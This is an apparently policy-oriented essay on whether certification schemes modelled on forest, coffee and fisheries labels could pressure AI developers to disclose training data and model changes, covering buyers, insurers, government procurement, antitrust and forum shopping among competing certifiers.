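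*Certifying China* (Sun 2022) reports that by March 2017 over 300 fisheries in 34 countries had adopted the MSC's standards, as had processors and retailers in 94 countries. So the scheme had spread much more widely among companies that handle and sell fish than among those that catch it. In China, seafood processors began to get MSC certificates in 2005, nine years before fisheries did. China is the world's largest seafood exporter, and its processors were probably certified first because foreign customers could make demands of them long before anyone made demands of the fishing boats.

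Sun also describes Mr H, who ran a state-owned tea company in Jiangxi province in the early 1990s and couldn't find customers. He tried new products, contacts in Shanghai and a government green-food award, without success. Then, at an international fair, German merchants told him they would be interested if his tea had an organic certificate that the European market recognised. In August 1997 they arrived with a certifier, inspected the farms and ordered 200 kilograms. Twenty years later his company was exporting more than 1,000 tonnes of organic and Fairtrade tea a year. Mr H opened his suppliers' farms to inspection because a buyer wanted the certificate, without anyone coercing or shaming him.

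Sun doesn't think Mr H's experience is typical of China, where many companies barely recognise the labels. In the three agricultural supply chains the book compares, certification spread quickly when it had support inside the Chinese state, especially from state-sponsored industry associations, which used it for their own aims and nudged local firms to join. Sun finds that in many cases this support mattered more than the market. Even Mr H got to his fair with help from a body under the agriculture ministry. This is a problem for the theory that buyers alone give a scheme its authority. Something similar happened in Britain, where a government body supplied much of the certified forest.

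In many markets, buyers also want less certified produce than farmers can supply, so some of it sells as ordinary coffee or cocoa and farmers get nothing for the inspections they paid for. *Global governance through voluntary sustainability standards* (Marx, Depoorter and colleagues, 2024) reports that nearly 15% of the world's coffee and tea area and more than 20% of its cocoa and cotton area had certification in 2021. Certified coffee area had fallen by a third since 2017, mostly because of a decline in one scheme, 4C. Marx and colleagues think a possible reason is that 4C had made its standard stricter, which would fit the trade-off between strictness and participation that Isman found in forests.

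### Why it worked where it did

Campaigners needed to persuade only a few companies. They could use letters and a few hundred demonstrations to reach the eleven American retailers and builders that made pledges, but these methods would not have worked on the millions of people who buy planks. Auld cites research on how American foundations helped organise and fund the campaigns, a role that is easy to forget when discussing market forces.

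The companies also had names that shoppers knew. Soybeans are a contrasting case, and Sun puts the certified share of the world's soy area at only 1.5%. Most soy goes into animal feed, so shoppers never see a brand that campaigners could easily target, and the largest importer is China, where campaign groups have little room to operate.

A buyer's leverage also depended on how easily it could replace its suppliers. B&Q bought wood from 22 countries, and Lowe's could swap tropical dowels for birch. Home Depot gets about 86% of its wood from North America, where a few very large loggers jointly backed their own scheme. This difference may be the main reason B&Q reached 70% FSC while Home Depot reached about 4%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since one is a share of stock and the other a share of sales by value, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap. B&Q had also asked for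 certification under one scheme by a set date, while Home Depot offered only a "preference".

A certificate is useful to a buyer only if the buyer can tell which goods it covers. Under the chain-of-custody system that B&Q describes, the forester numbers each stump and log, the sawmill links that number to its own certificate, and each later company adds its own record. If one company drops out of the chain, the wood can no longer be sold as certified, which is how Britain could certify 70% of its timber but deliver less than 10% with a label. B&Q took about three years to trace its wood and most of a decade to get it certified.

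Scholars Strategy Network's *How to Design Effective Non-State Certification Systems to Harness Markets* describes a chicken-and-egg process in which more certified supply brings more demand, which brings more supply. To start this process, it recommends quickly certifying firms that already obey strict laws, with no extra hurdles, because the early aim is to make membership normal and real improvement comes from the firms that join later. It argues that when campaigners instead raise the standard well above what the law already requires, the best firms leave, and it gives this as the reason leading companies in British Columbia and the Maritimes abandoned the FSC. This fits Irving's complaint of exclusion, since the people who shut Irving out also wrote the tougher rules.

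The advice is sensible, but anyone who wants disclosure will need a great deal of patience, because a scheme that follows it will start by certifying companies for what they already do. Starting with such easy standards works only if the scheme later gains the legitimacy that Bernstein and Cashore describe.

### Who joined, and what happened to the forests

The companies that joined were mostly those that could do so cheaply. According to Auld's survey of the research, certification favours large companies that own several stages of production and already face strict, enforced laws. Forest certification began as a response to tropical deforestation, yet about 85% of the certified area is in Europe and North America (Dröge, Depoorter and colleagues, 2025, *Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level*). By 2019 the FSC covered 5% of the world's forest. The Programme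 for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), a more flexible alternative founded by European forestry associations, covered 7.9%.

Dröge and colleagues tested whether certification had reduced forest loss. They compared the share of each country's forest with FSC or PEFC certification in each year from 2005 to 2019 with three satellite-based records: all loss of tree cover, temporary loss from forestry, and the net change in forest between 2000 and 2020. The first two comparisons covered 122 countries and the third 113. They used a regression that can fit curved relationships and controlled for income, population, corruption, the weight of farming and forestry in the economy, and forest area. For the two yearly records, they also controlled for the previous year's loss.

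The study found no sign that certification reduced forest loss of any kind. In the yearly comparisons, countries with ten percentage points more certification coverage had less than 0.01% more tree loss. Some of this is to be expected, because even a well-run forest is cut and replanted. The stricter FSC did no better than the PEFC.

Dröge and colleagues also review single-country studies, whose results are more varied. Most of these studies match certified forests or villages with similar uncertified ones, to avoid attributing pre-existing differences to certification.

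| Place | What researchers found about FSC certification |
|---|---|
| Chile | 13% less conversion of natural forest to plantations |
| Indonesia | Less forest loss in villages with certified logging concessions |
| Brazilian Amazon | Deforestation less likely |
| Peru | 0.1% less forest loss in one of three regions; no difference in another study |
| Cameroon | 0.03% less forest loss in one of four regions |
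| Mexico | No effect on deforestation |
| Sweden | No reduction in forest degradation, for FSC or PEFC |
| Russia | Similar harvests and clearcutting in certified and uncertified forests |

Certified forests do better on some other measures. In Gabon and the Republic of Congo, researchers found more large mammals, including forest elephants and gorillas, in certified forests than in uncertified ones. The evidence for farms is just as mixed. Marx and colleagues cite a study in which Fairtrade certification reduced health problems from pesticides among cocoa farmers in Côte d'Ivoire. In another study they cite, of coffee growers in Uganda and Ethiopia, it kept more children in school but did not reduce child labour on the farms. Marx and colleagues conclude that no scheme, sector or region has consistently met its stated goals.

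The country-level result is more convincing as evidence about who signs up than as proof that certification fails, because certified forests are a small part of most countries and any local benefit could disappear in a national average. If mainly firms that already behaved well join, a certificate will change little, however honestly the certifier inspects. A disclosure certificate for AI would probably first attract the developers with the least to disclose. Benjamin Cashore told Mongabay's *Do environmental advocacy campaigns drive successful forest conservation* (2018) that boycotts and market campaigns are only one step in a longer series, and the American loggers' experience supports his view.

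The choice of data also affected the answer. Two earlier international studies had linked FSC certification to less deforestation or more forest cover, but they used governments' self-reported figures, which can still count an area as forest after it has been cut down. Dröge and colleagues would have preferred to compare individual forests across the world, but neither the FSC nor the PEFC publishes precise maps of the land it has certified.

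## Who could demand certificates from AI developers

Buyers of AI generally know who made what they are buying, which is an advantage over B&Q, but they are in a weaker position in most other respects. They have only a handful of frontier developers to choose from, and each buyer is small. A customer that spends $10 million a year with Anthropic supplies about 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue, far less than Home Depot's tenth of the American lumber market. An effective demand for certificates would have to come from many buyers at once, or from an intermediary that serves many buyers.

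### Large companies

Microsoft, which both buys and sells AI, has one of the clearest rules. Its *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) covers any company that develops AI systems, such as large language models and general-purpose models, and provides them to Microsoft. These suppliers must declare every year that they meet Microsoft's data protection requirements, and must provide independent evidence that they meet the section on AI. They can either hire an assessor to check them against that section or submit a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI.

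Microsoft's sanction is automatic. The company gives each supplier a green or red status, and its purchasing software checks that the supplier is green before an order can go ahead. A supplier has 90 days to complete its declaration, and the team that runs the programme cannot extend the deadline. This arrangement is much closer to B&Q's dated target than to Home Depot's "preference".

It doesn't get Microsoft much information, though. The supplier chooses and pays the assessor, and must fix every problem before the assessor's letter goes to Microsoft. Microsoft therefore learns that the supplier passed, but not what the assessor found on the first visit. Microsoft can ask for the underlying evidence, and Schellman, a firm that performs such assessments, notes that under the 2026 rules a supplier that doesn't provide it may go red. Suppliers must also report privacy and security incidents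 involving data, which would give Microsoft some record of failures but miss many of the ways a model can go wrong.

Microsoft can easily drop a small chatbot vendor but would find it much harder to drop OpenAI, because it has invested heavily in the company and builds its own products on OpenAI's models.

Other large companies could adopt the same rule, and together they would have more influence. In the earlier Anthropic example, customers spending between $1.5 billion and $15 billion a year had to be ready to leave, depending on how easily the company could resell their capacity. Businesses that pay by usage provide about 80% of its revenue, or some $54 billion a year, so customers accounting for between 3% and 28% of that spending would have to insist on the certificate. A few dozen very large customers might be enough to reach 3%, but reaching 28% would probably take a common rule across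 an industry such as banking.

There is little sign yet of anyone demanding certificates from AI developers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts over 524 companies in the UK market for checking AI systems, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024. But it says independent third-party firms make up a relatively small part of this market and face many barriers.

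### Cloud marketplaces

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power and sell access to other developers' models through their clouds. As a condition of listing a model, they could ask its developer for a certificate, or for a notice period before the model is retired. Such a condition would reach thousands of customers at once. Microsoft's supplier rules come closest to this, but they cover what suppliers provide to Microsoft and don't specify whether that includes models customers buy through its marketplace.

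On paper, cloud companies have the strongest leverage over AI developers. Computing capacity is scarce, so Anthropic can replace a lost customer, but a cloud company can also replace Anthropic. If Amazon refused to rent Anthropic more machines, other customers would want them.

Amazon and Google have little motive to demand certificates from the developers whose models they sell. Both are large investors in Anthropic, so they would damage their own investment. They also sell their own models, Nova and Gemini, and would look hypocritical if they demanded more from rivals than from themselves. Both disclose little about their own training data, so before demanding provenance records from other developers, they would have to provide their own.

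### Governments

The most concrete demand about model updates comes from the US government. In September 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of federal agencies, issued an AI clause for its contracts, ahead of formal rulemaking. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, explains that the clause combines notice of model changes with access to the successor model and tests the buyer runs itself. An agency would learn from notice alone when its old model will disappear, but it needs access and tests to find out whether the new one still does the job.

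GSA got this without any certificate, much as B&Q had its suppliers trace their wood before asking them to certify it. A large buyer that knows which record it wants may do better to require it in the contract than to ask for a certificate. But only the buyer benefits, and smaller buyers may not get the same terms. Zava recommends the clause's structure to private companies but warns them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power.

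Even GSA had to bargain with industry over its AI clause. In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had major objections to the revised draft, including its possible exclusion of open-source AI. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the text that took effect on 19 October contained changes some industry groups had requested.

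Governments can also create demand for a label. NTIA's *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024), a report by the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, suggests that certification could help build a market for trustworthy AI. One of its models is ENERGY STAR, the government's voluntary label for energy-efficient products, which about 1,700 manufacturers and 1,200 retailers use. Federal purchasing helped the label after a 1993 executive order directed agencies to buy computers that qualified for it. NTIA accepts that a new AI certificate would struggle to gain legitimacy, though government purchasing could partly solve that problem.

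*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), written by contributors from more than two dozen organisations, proposes that independent auditors inspect developers' confidential records. It recommends that governments require an audit of the developer before buying AI for high-stakes uses such as health and defence. The government would specify how thorough the audit must be, which risks it must cover and which accreditation the auditor needs.

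### Insurers

Insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their coverage. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three standard exclusions for generative AI that more insurers are asking state regulators to let them use. The Insurance Services Office (ISO) wrote them. It is unrelated to the standards body behind ISO/IEC 42001. The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion of its own.

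| Exclusion | Type of policy | What the insurer no longer covers |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) arising from generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only the personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI |
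| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors and officers, professional errors, fiduciary liability | Claims over the use or development of AI, including failure to spot AI content from a third party |

Nobody knows yet how widely insurers will apply these exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expected rapid adoption. But she also said that broad exclusions make a policy less attractive and that some insurers may charge extra for the risk instead. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) found a split market in which most policies didn't mention AI at all. By November, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and most clients hadn't checked theirs.

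An insurer that excludes a risk from its policies has no further reason to look at a developer's records. Only an insurer that wants to sell cover needs to know what it is covering, and a small market for such cover has appeared. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has developed a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and a company that passes can get insurance for its agents. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, says that its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories and that this made insurance available for the agents its customers deploy. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, describes independent audits and quarterly attempts to break the system across more than a thousand scenarios.

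These are the companies' own promotional accounts, but they show firms submitting to repeated testing to get something they want. Neither company is a frontier developer. The pressure would reach frontier developers only if the insurer asked which model an agent runs on and charged less for audited models. Brundage and colleagues expect this to happen and cite AIUC's standard as an early example. Two of their co-authors work for AIUC, so they have a stake in the idea as well as expertise.

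Insurers have much less direct leverage over the largest developers. Anthropic's $1.5 billion book settlement equalled about eight days of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A company that size can pay many ordinary claims itself, and no insurer is likely to offer enough cover for a catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues accept that insurance probably suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the very uncertain risks of developing frontier models. They propose that governments require frontier companies that sell to them to carry explicit AI cover, which would give insurers leverage that the market doesn't.

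They also see insurance as a way of turning private records into public information. An insurer would inspect a developer's safety practices in confidence, and outsiders could then follow the price it charged over time as a measure of risk. But commercial insurers don't usually publish what each client pays, so somebody would also have to require or negotiate publication.

Copyright might give insurers their best reason to ask about training data. Insurance Journal cites a study by the broker Gallagher that found a 978% rise in AI-related lawsuits between 2021 and 2025, with copyright claims making up 11% of the cases. An insurer would be foolish to cover a developer against such claims without asking where its data came from. But a developer whose data came from questionable sources could choose not to buy the cover.

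### Investors

There is little sign that investors require a certificate before they invest. Brundage and colleagues mention investors' growing interest in AI risks and argue that audits could lower a developer's cost of capital, but they don't give an example.

An ordinary shareholder who sells in protest passes the shares to someone else, and the company loses no money. Investors have more leverage when a developer is raising new funds, as frontier developers often are. But a large investor can ask to see sensitive records privately before it invests, so it doesn't need a certificate. After investing, it shares the developer's interest in keeping a list of training sources away from people who might sue.

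Anthropic has sold shares to the public, so its shareholders can now file resolutions, as Trillium did at Home Depot. But Home Depot was also facing hundreds of demonstrations when it gave in.

### What hospitals wanted

Hospitals ought to be good customers for AI certificates, because AI tools can injure patients, hospitals are used to accreditation, and few of them can test an algorithm themselves. At the end of 2023, the leaders of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit whose members include hospitals and technology companies, proposed a national network of laboratories to test AI tools against common standards. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, promoted a plan for about 30 laboratories and said that at least 32 companies were interested in doing the testing. The Biden administration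 supported the idea, and two senior health officials joined CHAI's board as non-voting members.

Politics aside, it was unclear who would use the laboratories. When about 80 people from member organisations met to discuss them in October 2024, they were still asking who the main customers would be and who would pay. Anderson recalls talking a few months later to one of the country's best-resourced hospitals, which was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. Such hospitals wanted help checking whether the tools they had already installed were still accurate and whether they worked for some patients but not others. Anderson now says CHAI was wrong to think that hospitals would care most about testing before purchase.

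Critics including the venture capital firm a16z argued that Google, Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic had too much influence over CHAI and could use it to keep startups out. At a hearing in May 2024, the Republican congresswoman Mariannette Miller-Meeks saw "clear signs of attempt at regulatory capture", according to Gizmodo. Four Republican members of Congress asked the health department to "walk back support" for the laboratories, according to Fox's *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*.

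The attacks grew under the Trump administration. In October 2025 the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, called CHAI a potential "cartel" that could pressure startups to join to compete, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. Microsoft and Amazon then left the coalition, though Anderson says no hospital or other care provider did.

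By then CHAI had dropped the plan. Fierce Healthcare dates the plan's collapse to early 2025, although CHAI didn't announce the change until that June. CHAI turned instead to partnerships with companies that help hospitals manage their AI. One of its projects still resembles the original idea, with BeeKeeper AI testing different vendors' heart-failure models on data from two medical schools. In February 2026 CHAI asked its partner companies to stop describing themselves as certified by CHAI.

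Anderson has a reason to blame a lack of demand instead of his own management, and an executive who worked closely with CHAI blames the organisation for rushing into products before its members had agreed on a goal. The timing does support Anderson on one point, because the plan ended months before O'Neill's attack. CHAI mostly dealt with medical tools, not frontier models, but its experience suggests that buyers may care more about records of updates and failures than about a certificate that describes a model as it was when they bought it.

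### Could buyers agree to insist?

Competition law affects buyers who want to act together, although no court has found that CHAI was a cartel. In the United States, a hospital or bank is generally free to decide on its own to refuse uncertified AI. If competing buyers agree to refuse it, a developer could sue them for a group boycott under the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

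The Supreme Court considered a similar arrangement in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). A maker of gas heaters alleged that the American Gas Association had denied it a seal of approval after unfair tests that its competitors influenced, and that gas companies then wouldn't supply gas for its customers' heaters. The court allowed the case to go ahead. Judges have since become more willing to weigh the benefits of joint action, especially after *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985). They now mostly reserve automatic condemnation for powerful groups that cut a competitor off from something it needs.

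A group of hospitals that asked for a safety certificate open to any developer, with published criteria, would therefore have a reasonable defence. The hospitals don't compete with the developers and would gain nothing from excluding a safe product. The risk would be higher if established developers helped write the test and a startup failed it, which is roughly what CHAI's critics feared.

Buyers can avoid most of the danger by deciding separately. A scheme owner can publish a standard and model contract terms, and each buyer can then choose whether to use them. But no buyer can be sure the others will follow, and each has less reason to go first.

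### Is enterprise trust worth enough?

Brundage and colleagues argue that developers might volunteer for audits before anyone forces them to, if businesses will buy more from a company they can trust. One audit would save every bank and hospital from conducting its own. The law on what counts as careful use of AI is unsettled, so a customer that relied on an audited model could show it had acted reasonably if something went wrong. Without audits, a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost. An audited developer might also find faults before they become expensive, and have evidence to offer in court.

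Companies' current behavior offers some support for this. ElevenLabs and Intercom sought certificates though no law required them to. The three companies at the top of the Transparency Index also sell mainly to businesses, while Midjourney, which sells largely to individual subscribers, tied for last.

But Brundage and colleagues doubt that market pressure alone can make AI developers seek certification. Some developers don't prioritise business customers or don't sell much at all. Brundage and colleagues cite Safe Superintelligence, which has no enterprise buyers. Others may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners while their competitors pay for inspections. Government purchasing would also miss some frontier developers, since not all of them sell to governments, and Brundage and colleagues are unsure whether insurers, investors and business customers would fill that gap. They therefore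 treat pressure from customers and insurers as a stopgap and discuss legal requirements as the more complete solution.

They also argued in January 2026 that market discipline might be weak in an industry that could be years from profit. That worry looks less important for Anthropic, which has a lot to lose if its business customers stop trusting it. Their point about developers with few business customers still holds, and outsiders may know least about these companies.

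Even for Anthropic, it is unclear whether trust depends on these records. The company has built a very large business with corporate customers while publishing little about its training data. Its largest customers may have got better answers in private, but if so, they got them without a certificate, and nobody else can read them.

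## Competing schemes and the search for an easier certificate

Microsoft lets its AI suppliers choose between an assessor's check and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and presumably most take whichever is cheaper. If large buyers began to demand certificates from frontier developers, the developers could choose among schemes in a similar way, and those with something to hide would look for a scheme that didn't cover it. Economists call this forum shopping, after litigants who pick the court most likely to rule in their favor.

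### Strong companies can choose lenient certifiers

*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) gives the standard account. In the model, a company wants buyers to adopt a product whose quality they can't fully judge, and it first picks a certifier. Some certifiers care mostly about the company's interests and others mostly about the buyers'. The certifier studies the product and may ask for changes before endorsing it, and then the buyers decide whether to adopt it. A tougher certifier is less likely to approve, but its approval persuades more buyers.

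*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) tested an earlier version of the model. It treats the buyer's benefit as the sum of the strength everybody can see, the quality that only the certifier discovers, and any concessions the company makes, such as cheaper licences.

As an invented example, suppose a bank will buy from an AI developer if it expects the developer's visible strength and hidden quality to add up to at least zero. Hidden quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and +10. If visible strength is −3, the bank must expect the developer's hidden quality to average at least +3. Approval from a certifier that passes every developer with hidden quality above −4 is enough, because the average of the range from −4 to +10 is +3. The developer has a 70% chance of passing.

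| Visible strength | Average hidden quality the bank needs | Certifier must fail everything below | Developer's chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | −8 | 90% |
| −3 | +3 | −4 | 70% |
| −6 | +6 | +2 | 40% |

A developer at zero or above needs no certificate. The developer at −6 can improve its odds by making a concession, such as a guaranteed notice period before it retires a model. If the bank values that concession at three points, it can use the same certifier as the developer at −3. In the full model, a weaker company both makes more concessions and picks a tougher certifier.

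This is a problem for a disclosure scheme aimed at frontier developers. Businesses want the best models enough to accept usage limits, so Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already look strong to buyers. The model predicts that such companies will choose a lenient certifier or none at all, while less established companies will submit to strict ones. ElevenLabs and Intercom, which went through thousands of tests, fit that pattern.

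The model also assumes that buyers know how tough each certifier is. When they don't, a company can pick a lenient certifier without losing credibility. The forest managers Isman studied, for example, paid extra for lenient certifiers and got the same FSC label as everyone else.

Chiao and colleagues tested the model on nearly 60 organisations that set technical standards. A company that wants its patented technology in a standard can often choose which organisation to approach. As the model predicts, organisations friendlier to such companies demanded fewer concessions, and companies took mature technologies, whose value needed less proof, to the friendlier organisations. The link between friendliness and concessions was much stronger in fields with many competing organisations.

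Lerner and Tirole conclude that a company with few certifiers to choose from has to concede more than it would like. An AI scheme would therefore get more concessions from developers if it had no competitors. But Chiao and colleagues show that when there are few rivals, organisations that favour users are also tempted to ask for less, to attract the strongest technologies. A demanding AI scheme might similarly relax its requirements to sign up a famous developer.

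Companies told Chiao and colleagues that competitors often couldn't work out which of a company's many patents mattered to a standard, and that identifying them would reveal the company's strategy. Google has a similar worry about publishing its computing figures. Standards organisations that let companies charge "reasonable" royalties were much more likely to require patent disclosure, while those that insisted on free licences were less likely to. So to get disclosure, a certification scheme may need to let the company profit from what it discloses.

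Lerner and Tirole don't see forum shopping as a failure in itself. In their basic model, regulators can't improve on private choices when a product is mildly attractive, and partial regulation of an attractive product makes society worse off. But those results assume well-informed users, and in AI many of the people affected by a weak certificate, such as authors, aren't the developer's customers.

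### The loggers' alternative to the FSC

Environmental groups turned to certification after governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit (Cashore, Auld and colleagues, 2007, *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?*). The timber industry then built its own schemes, the SFI in the United States and PEFC in Europe. According to Auld, businesses have created alternatives to campaigners' programmes in most sectors that have certification, and several studies have found the business-run programmes less strict.

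The FSC and the SFI now cover about a third of America's commercially harvested timberland, including most corporate timberland. Their U.S. rules differ most where compliance is expensive.

| Issue | FSC | SFI |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous peoples | Requires their free, prior and informed consent | Requires a written policy that commits the company to respect their rights |
| Clearing forest for other uses | Prohibited, with limited exceptions | No specific policy |
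| Old-growth forest | Normally set aside for conservation | Company supports conservation programmes but needn't identify or restore old growth |
| Threatened species | Company must survey for them or assume they are present | Company must protect them at known sites |

The last row is the most relevant to AI disclosure. A company under the SFI rule has less to protect if it doesn't look for rare species. An AI scheme that asked developers to report only the copyrighted works they *knew* were in their training data would likewise reward them for not checking.

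Buyers could easily miss such differences. The SFI has rules for "Forests of Exceptional Conservation Value" and the FSC has rules for "High Conservation Value Forests". The names sound almost the same, but the SFI's rules are much less demanding.

### What rivalry did to the rules

Studies disagree on whether competition between schemes lowers their standards. Auld cites Overdevest's finding that producer-backed forest schemes raised their standards when others compared them with their competitors, but he also cites researchers who saw competition push standards down. He warns that a scheme with higher standards may weaken them if it tries to coordinate with a direct rival.

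Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. One comparison followed the FSC's and SFI's American rules on 48 social and environmental issues from 2008 to 2016. The researchers looked at how prescriptive each rule was, so a fixed limit on clearcutting, for example, counted for more than a requirement to have a plan. Most of the changes came in 2010, when both schemes revised their standards.

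| What happened in 2010 | Number of issues |
|---|---|
| Neither scheme changed its rules | 21 |
| The stricter scheme moved further ahead by adding requirements | 18 |
| The weaker scheme relaxed its rules | 3 |
| Both added requirements to a similar extent | 3 |
| The weaker scheme narrowed the gap by adding requirements | 1 |
| The stricter scheme relaxed its rules | 2 |

There was no race to the bottom, since the two schemes never both relaxed their rules on the same issue. But the weaker scheme rarely caught up. On 16 issues only the FSC added requirements, and it was already the stricter scheme on all of them. The SFI added requirements on other issues, such as staff training, public education, the appearance of logged land and using more of each tree. Many of these are things a logging company might do anyway, or that improve the whole industry's reputation. In 2015 the SFI tightened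 its rules on chemicals, plantations and tribal land, which probably cost its members something, while the FSC made no changes.

The international evidence is somewhat more favourable to the industry. Between 2008 and 2015, PEFC added requirements slightly faster than the FSC did, and came to cover a similar range of issues after adding rules on labour and Indigenous rights. But the FSC's rules on ecology were still significantly more prescriptive.

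These comparisons cover only written rules, so they don't show how well certifiers enforced them or whether rivalry caused the changes. Competition may also do harm when companies move between schemes. If a company leaves a strict scheme for an easier one, its forest is less protected even if neither scheme has changed its rules.

An industry-backed AI scheme could develop as the SFI did. It could add requirements every year, such as staff training, risk committees and standard forms for describing a model, without ever making developers list their data sources. A buyer who judged the scheme by the length of its rulebook would think it was getting stricter.

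### Schemes that leave room for rivals

Companies that can't get into the existing scheme may also set up or join another. Auld, in *How Private Programs Have Developed to Certify Social and Environmental Standards*, counts six certification programmes in fisheries and five in coffee but only two in forestry, presumably treating the SFI and other national schemes as part of PEFC. He partly attributes the difference to early decisions. Programmes that began locally, with narrow standards and immediate market success, took longer to expand and left room for competitors.

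Fair trade coffee began in the Netherlands in the late 1980s as a label for small growers organised in cooperatives. It sold well, and its supporters could have expanded it into a global programme, but the growers already in it had reason to resist because each new member would erode their advantage over uncertified growers. Supporters in different countries also disagreed about what a larger programme should cover, including whether to admit plantations.

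Another scheme, Utz Certified, accepted plantations. Fair Trade USA later left the international body that coordinates fair trade labels because it wanted to certify plantation coffee too. So a coffee company could have an ethical label without buying from the growers the original label was meant to help.

The new label was easier for plantations to get, since the old one had excluded them whatever they did. Fair Trade USA could reply that plantation workers also deserve protection, and that a label that excludes their employer gives them none. An AI scheme would face a similar argument over developers that won't reveal their past training data but would keep good records from now on. If it turned them away, another scheme could offer them a certificate for future models only, and buyers might not notice that it left out existing models.

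Early members would probably oppose changing the rules to admit such developers. If the first certified developers resembled IBM, which already publishes nearly everything a scheme might request, they would benefit from a standard that their larger competitors couldn't meet. The coffee experience suggests that a scheme owner should decide whom it eventually wants to certify before its first members have an interest in keeping others out.

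### The case for competing regulators of AI

Some scholars want private AI regulators to compete. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments decide what regulation must achieve and license private organisations to achieve it. Companies that build or use AI would have to hire a licensed regulator, but could choose which one and switch. Hadfield is a professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies.

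Hadfield and Clark think this would attract investment into technical methods of regulation that legislatures and government agencies couldn't develop quickly enough. A private regulator of self-driving cars, for instance, might collect data from the vehicles and use machine learning to spot dangerous driving. Competition would push regulators to find cheaper and more effective methods. In theory, they couldn't compete by being lenient, because each would have to achieve the results the government had set or lose its licence.

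In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary version. Government would license several private bodies, which would audit developers every year. A certified developer couldn't be sued in tort (the law of wrongful injury) when a customer misused its model to harm someone, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball also expects different bodies to specialise, for example in open models or in start-ups that sell AI agents.

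Ball has a clever answer to forum shopping. If the government revokes a private body's licence for negligence, every developer that the body certified loses its protection. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid a body known to be lax, because a disaster caused by one developer it certified could lead to the others losing their protection.

Mueller and Yoo (2025) make a wider argument for competition in *Taking Standards Seriously*, which favours voluntary standards for AI over conventional regulation. They argue that when several standards exist at once, companies can try them in parallel and keep what works. They concede that voluntary standards don't bind anyone and are vulnerable to industry capture, but they compare them with real governments, which are often slow and short of expertise. That comparison is fair, though a developer may disagree about which standards work with an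 author whose books it copied.

### The reply, and when each side is right

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, replies that developers would shop for the most lenient verifier, as issuers of securities did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. He argues that licensing wouldn't solve this, because a government can keep a market of verifiers honest only if it has enough expertise to second-guess them and enough independence to resist powerful companies. If it had both, there would be much less reason to hire private verifiers.

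A model in *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) helps to decide between them. In the model, each private regulator either invests in good detection methods or does almost nothing, and AI companies see which it has chosen before deciding how safely to behave. Without government payments, the regulators do almost nothing.

The outcome then depends on how the government pays the regulators. Suppose that careful work costs a regulator 1 for each company it oversees, that a careless regulator catches nobody, and that companies behave safely only when their regulator is careful. The payment of 3 in this example is invented.

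| What the government pays | Careful regulator earns | Careless regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 |
| 3 for every company | 2 | 3 |
| 3 for every unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| 3, unless the regulator missed unsafe behaviour | 2 | 0 |

A bounty for catching unsafe companies fails because a careful regulator deters its companies from misbehaving and then has nobody to catch. Bova and colleagues recommend the last rule, which depends on the government discovering what regulators miss. If the government found only a third of the misses, the careless regulator would earn 2 on average, as much as the careful one, so Weil is right that the scheme needs a competent government. But checking some of a verifier's work takes fewer experts than doing all of it, and Bova and colleagues found that a well-run market balanced safety against over-regulation better than direct regulation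 when the risks were uncertain.

A government can count car crashes and see which private regulator's clients have too many, but it has no similar count for training-data provenance, because nothing visible happens when a developer leaves a pirated library off its list. Someone would have to re-inspect a sample of the developers' records. Hadfield and Clark suggest something similar for tests of whether a model could help terrorists make biological weapons, with an expert group judging the testers' methods.

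The small number of developers is another difficulty. Hadfield and Clark say that a market needs enough business to support several regulators, and that governments might have to cap each one's share. If there were ten frontier developers and a cap of 30%, there would have to be at least four regulators, each with no more than three clients. A regulator that lost one client could then lose a third or more of its business. Revoking a regulator's licence would also be drastic, because up to three of the world's most important AI companies would have to find a new one at once. Ball admits that his version of this sanction is a blunt instrument, meant only for serious misconduct.

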